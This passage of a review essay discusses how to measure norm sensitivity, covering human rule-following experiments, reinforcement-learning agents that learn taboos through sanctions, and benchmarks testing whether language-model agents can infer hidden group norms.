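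Disagreement is a bigger problem if it is related to norm sensitivity. In their five-country paper, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov compared the ratings of 88 people who had also done the ball task. Rule-followers and rule-breakers agreed that an equal split was best, but rule-breakers were more lenient about giving less, perhaps to excuse their own selfishness.

If a dictator believes that others would rate keeping everything at −0.5 instead of −0.8, the gap to an equal split is 1.37, and splitting is worthwhile only if a unit is worth more than $3.65. If this dictator values a unit at $3.50 and keeps everything, a researcher who uses the average rating will wrongly conclude that their sensitivity is below $2.99. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest measuring beliefs about the norm, rule-following and choices in the same people, which would reveal such cases.

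### Respect for norms or obedience to the experimenter

A more basic objection to the rule-following tasks is that the experimenter announces the rule, so people who follow it may just be doing what they think the experimenter wants. When Kimbrough and Vostroknutov removed the statement of the rule from the traffic-light instructions, the average wait fell from 22.5 to 10.4 seconds, and only 12.5% of participants waited at every light. Most of the compliance therefore depended on the instruction rather than on habits from real streets.

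Kimbrough and Vostroknutov reply that wanting to meet the experimenter's expectations is itself a form of norm sensitivity. This is reasonable if the aim is to find people who respect rules in general. But by Bicchieri's definition, a social norm depends on what people expect of one another, and somebody may obey an authority while caring little about what their peers expect.

The better reply is that the tasks predict behavior in games where the experimenter announces no rule. People who only wanted to please the experimenter might also give more in a dictator game, but it is harder to see why they would cooperate in one public goods group and not in another. In the mixed groups, people who had waited longer responded more to what others contributed, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.078). The Turkish result is less helpful because the instructions in that experiment also stated a rule,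 that participants should pay all their income in tax, so obedience would explain both their behavior in the task and the tax they paid.

Bicchieri's conditions suggest a more precise test. Experimenters could tell some participants that most others had ignored the lights and saw nothing wrong with it. Participants following a social norm should then wait less, while those obeying the experimenter should keep waiting. Later traffic-light experiments examine in more detail why people follow the rule.

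## Compliance from respect for rules and compliance from fear of punishment

Someone who waits at a red light may respect the rule or may be afraid of a fine. While a police officer is watching, both motives lead to the same behavior. The penalty model can represent them separately if it has two terms:

U(violate) − U(comply) = g − C − p × F

Here g is what the person privately gains by breaking the rule. C is the violation cost, which the person bears whether or not anybody notices. The last term is the expected sanction, the probability p that others detect the violation times the penalty F they then impose.

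Suppose two diners can each skip a walk by leaving their trays behind, and skipping it is worth 3 to each of them. Mira would feel bad about breaking the tray norm (C = 4) but doesn't care what others say to her (F = 0). Jonas has no respect for the norm (C = 0) but hates being told off (F = 4). The table shows how often each leaves the tray behind under Boltzmann choice with β = 1.

| Chance that somebody notices | Mira leaves the tray | Jonas leaves the tray |
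|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 27% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 0% | 27% | 95% |

If somebody always notices, any other split of the 4 units between C and F would also give 27%, so an observer in that canteen can't tell the motives apart however long they watch. Comparing compliance at different levels of monitoring separates them, because only the expected sanction depends on p. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests a similar measure, in which motivation is more intrinsic the less compliance depends on external rewards.

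The comparison has two weaknesses. First, diners respond to the probability of detection they have in mind, so if Jonas wrongly suspects a hidden camera, his behavior will look like Mira's. Second, behavior without monitoring reveals only g − C, so respect can still be mistaken for private reward. To measure respect, an experimenter has to know what people gain by breaking the rule, and the easiest way is to pay them for breaking it.

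### A rule that helps nobody

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, attribute compliance to four motives: intrinsic respect for rules, extrinsic incentives, social expectations and social preferences. Social expectations are beliefs about what other people do and approve of, and social preferences are concern for how one's actions affect others. In the formula above, extrinsic incentives cover the money in g and the expected sanction. Social preferences also change g, and respect for rules and social expectations both contribute to C.

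The experiments had 14,034 participants, most of them American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. The main task was a simpler version of Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's, with a single traffic light. Participants started with $1 and lost 5 cents per second until they moved a circle past the light and over a finish line. The rule in the instructions was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds. The supplement to *Why people follow rules* gives typical earnings of $0.35 for people who waited and $0.85 for people who didn't. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule harmed nobody and brought no penalty.

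Even so, 70% of participants waited. The share was 58% when they first had to answer questions about how much each choice would earn them, and 60% in an abstract version where they had to wait for a cross to disappear. Most participants complied at baseline in every version, although a purely selfish person would never have waited.

Gächter and colleagues then asked how much of this compliance depended on other people. Although the rule was pointless, observers who read about the task expected a typical compliance rate of 60%, and 90% thought that most people would consider breaking the rule inappropriate. Other participants decided in advance what they would do in five situations, which differed in how many people complied or how many disapproved of violations. The situation that matched the real figure determined their pay.

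| Participant's choices | When others' disapproval varied | When others' compliance varied |
|---|---|---|
| Always followed the rule | 19% | 20% |
| Followed it once enough others disapproved or complied | 30% | 31% |
| Never followed it | 29% | 34% |
| No consistent pattern | 22% | 15% |

This is close to the test Bicchieri's definition suggests. People in the second row treat the rule as a social norm, whereas those in the first row seem to have their own reasons.

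In a further experiment, participants watched up to six earlier players during their second attempt at the task. When all six ran the light, 55% of participants still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody. Seeing others wait made little difference, but a single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about eight percentage points.

### Adding a victim and a fine

The last set of experiments added other motives one at a time. In one version, breaking the rule canceled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Two more versions kept the donation and added a 10% or 90% chance of a computer inspection, which took all the earnings of anyone who had broken the rule. Separate participants said what they would do in the five situations.

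| Version | Followed the rule | Would follow it whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55% | 27% |
| Donation at stake | 61% | 39% |
| Donation and 10% inspection | 62% | 41% |
| Donation and 90% inspection | 78% | 57% |

Waiting earns $0.35. With a 10% chance of inspection, running the light earns 0.9 × $0.85, or about $0.77, on average. With a 90% chance, it earns less than $0.09. Somebody who obeyed only from fear of punishment, and cared only about average earnings, would therefore never wait in the first three versions and always wait in the fourth. But more than half waited when waiting was costly, and 22% ran the light in the fourth version. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some of the 22% were gambling and that others expected people to break the rule and did the same.

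The two-term model can convert the compliance rates into a rough dollar estimate of C, the cost of violating the rule. If everyone has the same C, follows Boltzmann choice and cares about average earnings, the effect of the 90% inspection implies a β of about 1.03 per dollar. Baseline compliance then implies a C of about $0.68, and the donation is worth about $0.27 to the participant. The model also predicts 63% compliance under the 10% inspection, close to the actual 62%. But with such a low β, even a person with no respect for the rule would wait 37% of the time, which the model treats as noise. Since some people said they would always wait and others said they never would, C more likely varies a lot between people.

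Gächter and colleagues conclude that respect and social expectations explain most of the compliance, because 55% of people complied before the other motives were added. This is true for the order they used, but the 90% inspection rate would have given even people with no respect for rules a good reason to wait, so fear alone might also have produced most of the 78% compliance. The experiment can't test this, because nobody can remove participants' respect for rules and then add the fine.

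The last column gives the share of people who complied regardless of what others did, which rose from 27% to 57% as the researchers added the donation and the inspections. This share is also a flawed measure of respect, because a person who fears a fine has reason to comply whatever others do. Unconditional compliance is therefore evidence of respect only in the baseline version, which had no victim and no fine.

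### What else might look like respect

Across the baseline experiments, about 23% of people followed the rule unconditionally, and Gächter and colleagues treat this as a minimum estimate of respect for rules. They rule out some other explanations fairly well. Someone who chose at random in all five situations would have only about a 3% chance of following the rule every time. Habits from real traffic can't explain why the abstract task gave similar results. Online workers might have worried that the researchers would withhold approval of their work, but 60% of students in a university laboratory also waited.

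As in the earlier traffic-light experiments, some participants may instead have complied to please the researchers, who stated the rule. Gächter and colleagues accept this because a rule is by nature a demand.

*Why do people follow social norms?* (Gross and Vostroknutov, 2022) reviews two of the possible reasons people feel bad about breaking a rule unobserved. They may have internalized norms after experiencing or seeing punishment, so that a violation now makes them feel guilty or ashamed. They may also want to keep thinking of themselves as decent. Both would count as part of C, because they don't depend on being watched. Gächter and colleagues found that people more prone to shame were more likely to follow the rule, which fits both explanations. So some of what the formula classifies as respect may be the lasting effect of earlier punishment.

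In a later run in 2021, reported in the supplement, only 25% of 381 people followed the rule. Gächter and colleagues discount this result because 60% of participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Those with experience complied 15% of the time and the others 32%. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the low rates, since compliance in the main study was higher on the second and third attempts than on the first. The researchers' doubts about the 2021 sample seem reasonable, but the result is a reason not to treat 55–70% as a constant of human behavior.

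### When ChatGPT sets the rule

If people obey out of deference to a human authority, they should be less willing to obey a machine. *AI versus humans as authority figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested this with 977 Americans. Participants started with 20 coins, each worth 10 cents, and lost one every second. They could stop at any time and keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus sign, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Half were told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and half that another user of the recruitment platform had.

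64.3% of participants followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% followed the human's, although Suri and colleagues had predicted more compliance with the human's rule. Their statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction. Participants also had similar expectations for the two rules about how many others would comply and how strongly people would disapprove of violations.

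This was not because participants saw ChatGPT as a person. On an 11-point scale of closeness, they rated ChatGPT 3.9 on average and a fellow user 5.7. In both groups, people who felt closer to the rule setter were more willing to comply in the five hypothetical situations, by about two percentage points per point on the scale. Closeness didn't clearly predict what they did in the coin task.

The result suggests that people may respond to the rule and to what they expect of each other more than to whoever set it. But the researchers wrote the rule in both cases. They asked earlier users and ChatGPT whether they would impose it, and the answer was yes from 28% of the users and in 45 of 100 ChatGPT sessions. Participants may therefore have seen the experimenter as the real authority throughout. A stronger test would have ChatGPT write the rules in a setting where nobody else seemed to endorse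 them.

### Agents that start with no respect for rules

Fear is easier to isolate in simulated agents because a programmer can leave respect out. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities did this in the early 2020s with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put eight agents at a time in a world with berries of 24 colors. Each berry was worth 4 points. One color was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it reduced the value of every berry to 1. By then an agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one was poisonous.

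Agents could also fire a beam at each other. The agent that fired lost 20 points, and the agent it hit lost 35. In two of the three conditions, eating a taboo berry gave an agent a mark that only the others could see. An agent that hit a marked agent gained a net 15 points instead of losing 20.

| Condition | Taboo berries | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | They never learned to avoid the poison |
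| Important rule | The poisonous berry | They learned to avoid it |
| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and a harmless one | They learned to avoid the poisonous berry sooner and more thoroughly |

The researchers measured how long agents spent poisoned, how many taboo berries they ate, whom they punished, and how many points the group earned after subtracting points lost through punishment. Both groups with taboos eventually earned more than the group without rules. Midway through training, the group with the silly rule earned the most. The difference from the important-rule group was significant in three of ten periods, and in two after correcting for multiple tests.

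The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, which only lost them points. Then they became better at punishing marked ones, and the number of such punishments rose. Agents began eating fewer taboo berries only after that, and punishments became rarer again. This order makes sense because an agent has no punishment to fear until the group can enforce the taboo. A taboo berry is worth 4 points and a punishment takes away 35, so if there is nothing else to eat, avoiding the berry is worthwhile only when more than about 11% of violations are punished.

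The silly rule helps because it gives agents more chances to practice punishing violations. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, but avoiding a taboo berry requires learning about that berry. Across 15 groups with only the important rule, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule added, the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance (−0.39, p = 0.15).

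An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), also varied the environment. The silly rule tended to help more when there were more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though the benefit did not increase steadily. The extra rule's benefits may therefore outweigh its drawbacks mainly when individuals are unlikely to discover the danger for themselves.

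Köster and colleagues supplied both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them. The simulations therefore explain how agents can learn to enforce and obey a given rule, but not where the rule or the wish to punish comes from.

They also tested each agent alone in an empty room with a single object. Agents from the groups with taboos still tended to avoid the taboo berries, with nobody there to punish them. These agents had learned to avoid the berries only because of punishment, but by the earlier comparison of monitored and unmonitored behavior, they would seem to respect the rule. They apparently associated the berries with a loss and hadn't learned that the loss depended on other agents being present. The same could be true of a person who waits at a red light on an empty street, so compliance without monitoring doesn't prove that somebody values the rule.

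### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster et al., 2021), agents had to work out for themselves what was punishable. Whenever one agent was close enough to punish another by zapping it, all agents received a record of what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Each agent trained its own neural network classifier on these records to estimate the probability of a zap in a given situation.

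The agent then got an additional reward that depended on whether its own punishments agreed with the classifier:

- a bonus if it zapped when the classifier gave a zap a probability of at least 0.5
- a penalty, usually twice as large, if it zapped when the probability was lower
- nothing if it didn't zap

This reward gives agents a built-in motive to enforce what the group enforces, but not to comply. Agents complied only to avoid being zapped, so their violation cost C was still zero.

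The researchers tested the agents in two games. In one, 16 agents planted and ate berries of three colors, and each color grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, so they had to agree on a color and share the work of planting. In the other game, agents had to clean up one of two kinds of pollution to make apples grow, and cleaning both equally produced no apples. An agent's color showed what work it had last done and turned gray after the agent ate, which made freeloaders easy to spot.

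In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups of otherwise similar agents without it. The classifier changed whom agents zapped. Those that planted the group's dominant color were less likely to be targets than freeloaders or agents that planted another color. The gains didn't come from less fighting, since the number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game.

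The classifier amplified whatever pattern of zapping arose early. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Agents also zapped each other to compete for food, and the classifier could not distinguish this from disapproval.

Vinitsky and colleagues also varied the design in the cleaning game. When each agent learned only from the zaps it had witnessed, the group did better than without a classifier but worse than with public records. When the classifier kept learning throughout training, instead of stopping after 50 million steps as it normally did, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop breaking a rule, the classifier gets no more examples of punishment for it and forgets the rule.

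Learners in later work, including Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard agents and those in *Reading the Room*, start with more knowledge and so depend less on punishment. The DeepMind studies are still useful for understanding sanctions, because their agents had no other reason to comply.

### Sanctions as evidence and as a reason

A sanction can change behavior by providing evidence that a norm exists and by giving people a reason to obey it. Suppose a walker would save five minutes by crossing a lawn. If there is a norm against crossing, violating it is as bad for the walker as losing C minutes, and it also brings a chance of a fine that is as bad as losing ten minutes. The table shows the sum of C and the expected loss from the fine, multiplied by the probability that the norm exists, for one walker who respects norms and one who doesn't.

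| What the walker has learned | Probability of a norm | Chance of a fine if there is one | Expected cost of crossing if C = 8 | Expected cost of crossing if C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| A passer-by mentions the rule | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| A gardener fines somebody | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Cameras catch everybody | 0.9 | 1.0 | 16.2 | 9.0 |

At first, both walkers cross. The passer-by's remark is enough to make the respectful walker go around, and seeing the fine adds little. The other walker keeps crossing until the cameras are installed. A sanction can therefore change the behavior of people who aren't afraid of it, because they learn from it about a rule they are willing to follow.

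The two roles can also reinforce each other. *Punish and Voice* (2013) compared punishment, messages and a combination of the two in a public goods game, and reported that punishment increased cooperation when people combined it with a signal about the norm. Its simulated agents consider the costs and benefits of cooperating and how prominent the norm is, so a sanction can affect them by changing either.

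In the berry world of Köster and colleagues, a sanction works only as a deterrent, because the agents lose 35 points but have no concept of a norm. For the agents built by Vinitsky and colleagues, a sanction is also evidence. Every agent's classifier learns from public zaps which behavior the group punishes, and the agent uses this to learn whom to punish. Only the agent that gets hit receives the penalty, which teaches it what to avoid.

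People may also learn how to punish by watching others do it. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) investigates whether people who watch others punish some violations can infer general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations. A newcomer needs such rules to estimate p and F, because knowing that a norm exists isn't enough to tell how often or how severely the group punishes violations.

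### When nobody needs to be punished

When enforcement works, observers see little evidence of it. In the berry world, punishments became rare once agents avoided the taboo berries. A newcomer who arrived at that point would see a group that follows the rule and hardly ever punishes anyone, just as they would if all its members respected the rule.

The newcomer could learn more by watching what happens after enforcement stops. People who respect the rule should keep complying, while those who fear punishment should start to break it once they notice the change. But someone who fears punishment and so never breaks the rule may not find out that the punishments have ended. For example, a diner who was scolded years ago for leaving a tray behind may still return it every day in a canteen where nobody would object.

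## Language-model agents as newcomers to a community with unknown norms

The berry-eating agents had to learn everything by trial and error, but a language model has read about many human norms before it joins any group. If it waits its turn in a queue, an observer can't tell whether it learned this from the group or from its training. Two studies from late 2026 avoid this problem by using invented rules that no model could have read about. Both measure normative competence, the ability to infer a group's enforced norms from behavior and sanctions and adjust to them.

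### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated public place, such as a café or a library, laid out as a grid. Each simulation has six to ten agents, divided into three groups by shirt color. The newcomer has a two-part errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Everyone is subject to a norm that the newcomer doesn't know. Agents can break the norm, but a red X visible to everyone then marks the offender for one step. The 50 norms fall into four families.

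| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter zigzags |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

The newcomer's reward on each step is

R = R_task − λ × ω

where ω is 1 if the newcomer has just broken the norm and 0 otherwise, and λ is 20. Each part of the errand earns 10 points, each step costs 0.1 and each collision costs 5. One violation therefore cancels the whole errand, and a newcomer that maximizes this reward should never break a rule it knows. In terms of the earlier two-term model, detection is certain and the violation cost C is zero, so the reward gives the newcomer no reason to comply except the sanction.

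The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. With every move, it writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. One of the other agents ignores the norm, which gives the newcomer violations to observe. Li and colleagues then freeze the final guess and test the newcomer on six new errands, three in the café and three in a layout it hasn't seen. On every errand, the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means finishing both parts without a violation.

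| Newcomer | Parts of the errand finished, café | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four small models | 49.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 100% | 88% | 88% |

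GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in the café fell from 56% to 9% when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best current agents can do.

The human figure uses only the best performance on each norm, so it doesn't show how well a typical person does. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, or about four people per norm. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, the best of four would succeed 88% of the time. Li and colleagues included people to check that the tasks were solvable, and the figure does show that.

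The two leading models also had different strengths. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 67% of café errands with queueing norms, compared with 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation norms, 48% to 30%.

Neural networks trained by trial and error for a million steps per norm reached at most 12.7%. Without penalties, they finished nearly every café errand but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps standing still, which avoids sanctions but doesn't complete the errand.

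### What changed the newcomers' guesses

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score how closely each written guess matched the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly leveled off, but the newcomers kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions.

Newcomers' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after others complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. The model dropped this guess only after receiving a sanction itself. Human participants mainly said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

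Some of this difference is reasonable. A compliant move usually fits many possible rules, so it should change the newcomer's beliefs less than a sanction does. But a newcomer can learn as much from seeing someone else sanctioned for a move as from being sanctioned for it, at least when the norm applies to both.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. When the newcomer received a sanction, the prompt described it in text and the memory recorded it. Sanctions on other agents appeared only as a red X in the picture, and the memory recorded where those agents had stood but not whether they had received an X. The models may therefore have overlooked or forgotten these sanctions. Researchers could check by describing and storing both kinds of sanction in the same way. The 173 moves are harder to explain this way, since the prompt listed everyone's position at every step and the model only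 had to notice that no X appeared.

Group chats provide weak evidence that strong models can learn norms from example. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) had models join chats whose other members followed a hidden norm and objected to violations. The more often members had demonstrated the norm before Claude Opus 4.7 first broke it, the less often the model broke it afterwards (a correlation of −0.33). Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern (−0.24), but four open-weight models showed none. The evidence is weak because a model whose usual style happens to suit a norm will tend to break it late and rarely, even if it learns nothing.

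### Extra rules and extra training

Newcomers in the café often inferred rules that didn't exist, as the learner in the orchard did. Claude Opus 5 frequently listed four or more rules in its final guess. Across all its guesses, 43% of the rules were spurious and another 29% only repeated its instructions. When the norm was that the queue should bend to the left, it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid. Such additions don't lower the joint success rate as long as the newcomer can still finish its errand, so the model with the highest score didn't necessarily infer the norm most accurately.

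Li and colleagues also tried to teach normative competence to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, with separate training for each family. The most successful training had the model both choose permitted moves and judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. On norms it hadn't seen, the model's accuracy at judging violations rose from 53% to 84%. Its joint success in the café rose from zero to only 13.7%, or 7 of 51 errands. After training, its guesses still barely changed when it saw other agents comply or receive sanctions. A larger model might benefit more, but better judgment about single moves was not enough for this one to succeed on most errands.

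### A debate that only rule-followers can join

*Reading the Room* replaces the café with a debate. Three language models answer difficult exam questions and revise their answers over several rounds. Two are established members who follow one of 48 rules about how to write, and the third is a newcomer. The rule might be to include a star emoji, use the word "true" exactly twice, or write "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's latest message follows the rule, the members send the newcomer their reasoning. Otherwise, they send only "No response."

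The newcomer is a small model, Gemma 3 4B. It answers more questions correctly when it can read the members' reasoning, so it has an incentive to learn the rule. It first watches the members debate, then gradually takes part more often over the course of 50 questions.

A newcomer that could only remember its last ten debates rarely followed the rule, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet. However, the researchers didn't mention in its prompt that there might be a rule. They told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to engage, which could easily lead a model to try being polite instead of looking for a missing emoji.

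*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) found that a hint can make models much more likely to follow an unstated norm. The models read a group chat whose members followed such a norm, such as answering yes/no questions with a single word, and then wrote the next message. Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of 38 chats. When the prompt added that the conversation might contain a repeated pattern or norm, this rose to 81.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 36.8% to 84.2%, but GPT-5.5 hardly changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. Claude Sonnet may therefore have failed in the debate partly because it did not look for a rule, as well as because it had difficulty finding one.

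The researchers next gave the newcomer a normative module, a type of component that *Normative Modules* (2024) proposed to help language-model agents cooperate. The module edits each message to fit the norm before the members see it, and it can run on a stronger model than the newcomer. *Reading the Room* compares four designs.

| Module | What it learns from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Members' past conversations | Rewrites the message to match them, without stating a rule |
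| Infer and edit | Members' past conversations | States a rule and then applies it |
| Contrastive | Members' conversations, and newcomer messages that they refused to answer | Looks for a rule that explains the difference and applies it |
| Theory of mind | Members' and newcomer's messages | Estimates what each member believes the norm is and how strongly they enforce it, then states and applies a rule |

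Direct edit was the most reliable, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Modules on Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while those on Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano averaged about 35%. The infer-and-edit module depended especially on the model, following the norm 63% of the time on Gemma 4 31B but only 6% on Qwen3 8B. Rules that required adding a symbol or phrase were the easiest to follow, at 61%, and rules that required an exact count were among the hardest, at 17%.

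The contrastive module may have been at a disadvantage because the prompt for its editing step asks for plain text with no special characters, while many of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. Even if the module inferred such a norm correctly, it would have had conflicting instructions about whether to follow it.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

In another experiment, the members also had personal habits that didn't affect whether they shared their reasoning. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but members' messages also contained a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The theory-of-mind module treated all four as required in every response.

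This kind of copying was common. Combinations of module and model that followed the true norm more often also copied the habits more often, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because copying any one of the three habits counted. If a module reproduced each of the four patterns (the norm and the three habits) half the time, independently of the others, it would follow the norm in 50% of messages but copy at least one habit in 87.5%. Still, a newcomer that could tell the norm from the habits should have copied very few habits.

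It is unsurprising that the direct-edit and infer-and-edit modules copied habits, since they learned only from members' conversations and had no examples of refusals to show which patterns mattered. The direct-edit prompt even asked for a message consistent with the patterns in those conversations. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules had more information and seem to have copied habits somewhat less, but they often added habits to the norm even when they identified it correctly.

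The members' different habits were another clue. If one member never uses a star and the others still share their reasoning with that member, using a star can't be a condition of taking part. The theory-of-mind module could not easily use this clue because it received the members' messages without their names.

The researchers then added a drawback to copying by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the word limit. A newcomer that copied these habits would have little room left to answer the question or follow the norm.

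The penalty didn't make the newcomers more selective. With modules running on Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than 50%. *Reading the Room* concludes that the models kept copying regardless of the penalty, and contrasts them with preschool children, who copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

The fall in norm-following is only indirect evidence for this. A sonnet at the start of a message may also distract a model from a small symbol later in the message, which would make the norm harder to learn even without a word limit. Researchers could separate these effects by testing the same habits with and without the limit.

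### Why the studies disagree about copying

Li and colleagues ran a similar test and got a more encouraging result. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every step. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight.

The model did worse on the other two norms, both of which banned a door. When the banned door was at the bottom, the model took the others' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban. So a habit could still distort its beliefs. But the researchers had selected norms with perfect scores, so the scores on one or two might have dropped on a second attempt even without a habit.

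The studies also measure different things. In the debate, a habit counts as copied whenever it appears in the newcomer's message. In the café, the researchers checked whether the newcomer finished its errand without a violation and whether it named the habit as the norm. A newcomer could copy the pauses and still do perfectly on both checks, because it loses only 0.1 points for each step it stands still. The café result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mistake the habit for the norm, but it may still have copied the habit.

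The tasks differ in how easily a newcomer can discover that a habit is optional. In the café tests with the door habit, the newcomer's instructions named the door it had to use, which could differ from the one everyone else used. In the tests with pauses, the quickest way to finish was to keep walking. A newcomer that just did its errand would therefore tend to break the habit and see that no X followed.

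In the debate, the newcomer has no incentive to leave out the star. If its message contains all four patterns, the members share their reasoning, and the newcomer never learns that three of the patterns were unnecessary. It would have to omit patterns one at a time to find out, and the modules' prompts don't suggest doing this.

Sanctions were also much clearer in the café. A red X marked one agent's latest move, and newcomers could see other agents receive it. "No response" rejects an entire message without indicating what was wrong, and because both members always comply, the newcomer never sees anyone else refused. In the chats that Jacniacki and Bilski studied, models apologized or otherwise backed down after 80.4% of direct objections but 61.4% of mocking imitations, which suggests that clarity helps.

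GPT-5.6 Sol is also a much stronger model than those that ran the modules, but that alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In the debate, better norm-following came with more copying. A fairer comparison would use GPT-5.6 Sol as a module in the debate and count how often newcomers in the café copy a habit they don't believe is a rule.

High scores on Winiarek and colleagues' test don't show that a model can distinguish norms from other repeated patterns. Their chats contain no sanctions, and the repeated pattern they test is always the norm, so a model could score very well by copying repeated patterns indiscriminately.

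### What the other members want

Neither study tests whether the newcomer can infer other members' private goals. In the café, the newcomer sees where other agents go but not what their errands are. Inferring those errands could help it recognize detours that suggest a norm, but the score depends only on the newcomer's own errand and violations. In the debate, everyone has the same goal of answering the question.

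The unenforced habits are the closest thing to a private reward in either study. A member who likes stars might use them whatever the group requires, and a newcomer who concludes that everyone must use stars has mistaken one member's taste for a rule. The newcomer can avoid this mistake by learning what the group enforces, without finding out whether the member likes stars or uses them out of habit.

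To test for both kinds of knowledge, researchers could give the agents in the café favorite seats and sometimes impose a seating norm. The newcomer would then choose a seat for another member in a café without that norm. If it chose the seat where the member had always sat, it might pick one the member had only tolerated because of the norm.

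## What goes wrong when norm-following is read as preference, and the reverse

An observer can mistake norm-following for preference, or the reverse. Either interpretation can fit the observed behavior, so the harm usually appears later, when someone acts on the mistake in a new situation.

### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In Sen's example, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Write x for taking nothing, y for the first apple and z for the second, and let C be what she chooses from a given menu:

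C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

These choices break a standard requirement of economic theory. Someone who picks y when x and z are also available should still pick y when z is gone. If the guest cares only about fruit, they prefer an apple to nothing on one evening and have the opposite preference on the next.

The puzzle disappears once we know that she likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, generalize this idea by writing a norm as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. The apple norm has a single pair, the menu {x, y} and the option y. A choice then only has to be at least as good as the other permitted options. With one apple in the basket, taking nothing is the only permitted option, so we can't infer from the guest's restraint whether she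 likes apples. With two apples, the norm forbids nothing, and she takes one.

A learner that considers only fruit will get her tastes wrong. Suppose an apple is worth 2 to her, taking the last one in company has a violation cost of 4, and she follows Boltzmann choice with β = 1. If we count two apples as one option, she takes an apple 88% of the time when there are two and 12% of the time when there is one. From equal numbers of both kinds of dinner, the learner finds that she takes an apple half the time and infers that apples are worth nothing to her. From only baskets with one apple, it infers that she dislikes them, and an assistant might take apples off her shopping list.

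A reversal like this is evidence of a norm, but not proof. Sen also describes someone who would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well. This person learns something about the host from the longer menu. Similarly, a guest who sees a single apple left may suspect that everyone else had a reason to reject it. An observer could check by leaving her alone with one good apple.

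### Public support for what people privately reject

When people hide their preferences from one another, they may all end up following a rule that hardly anyone wants.

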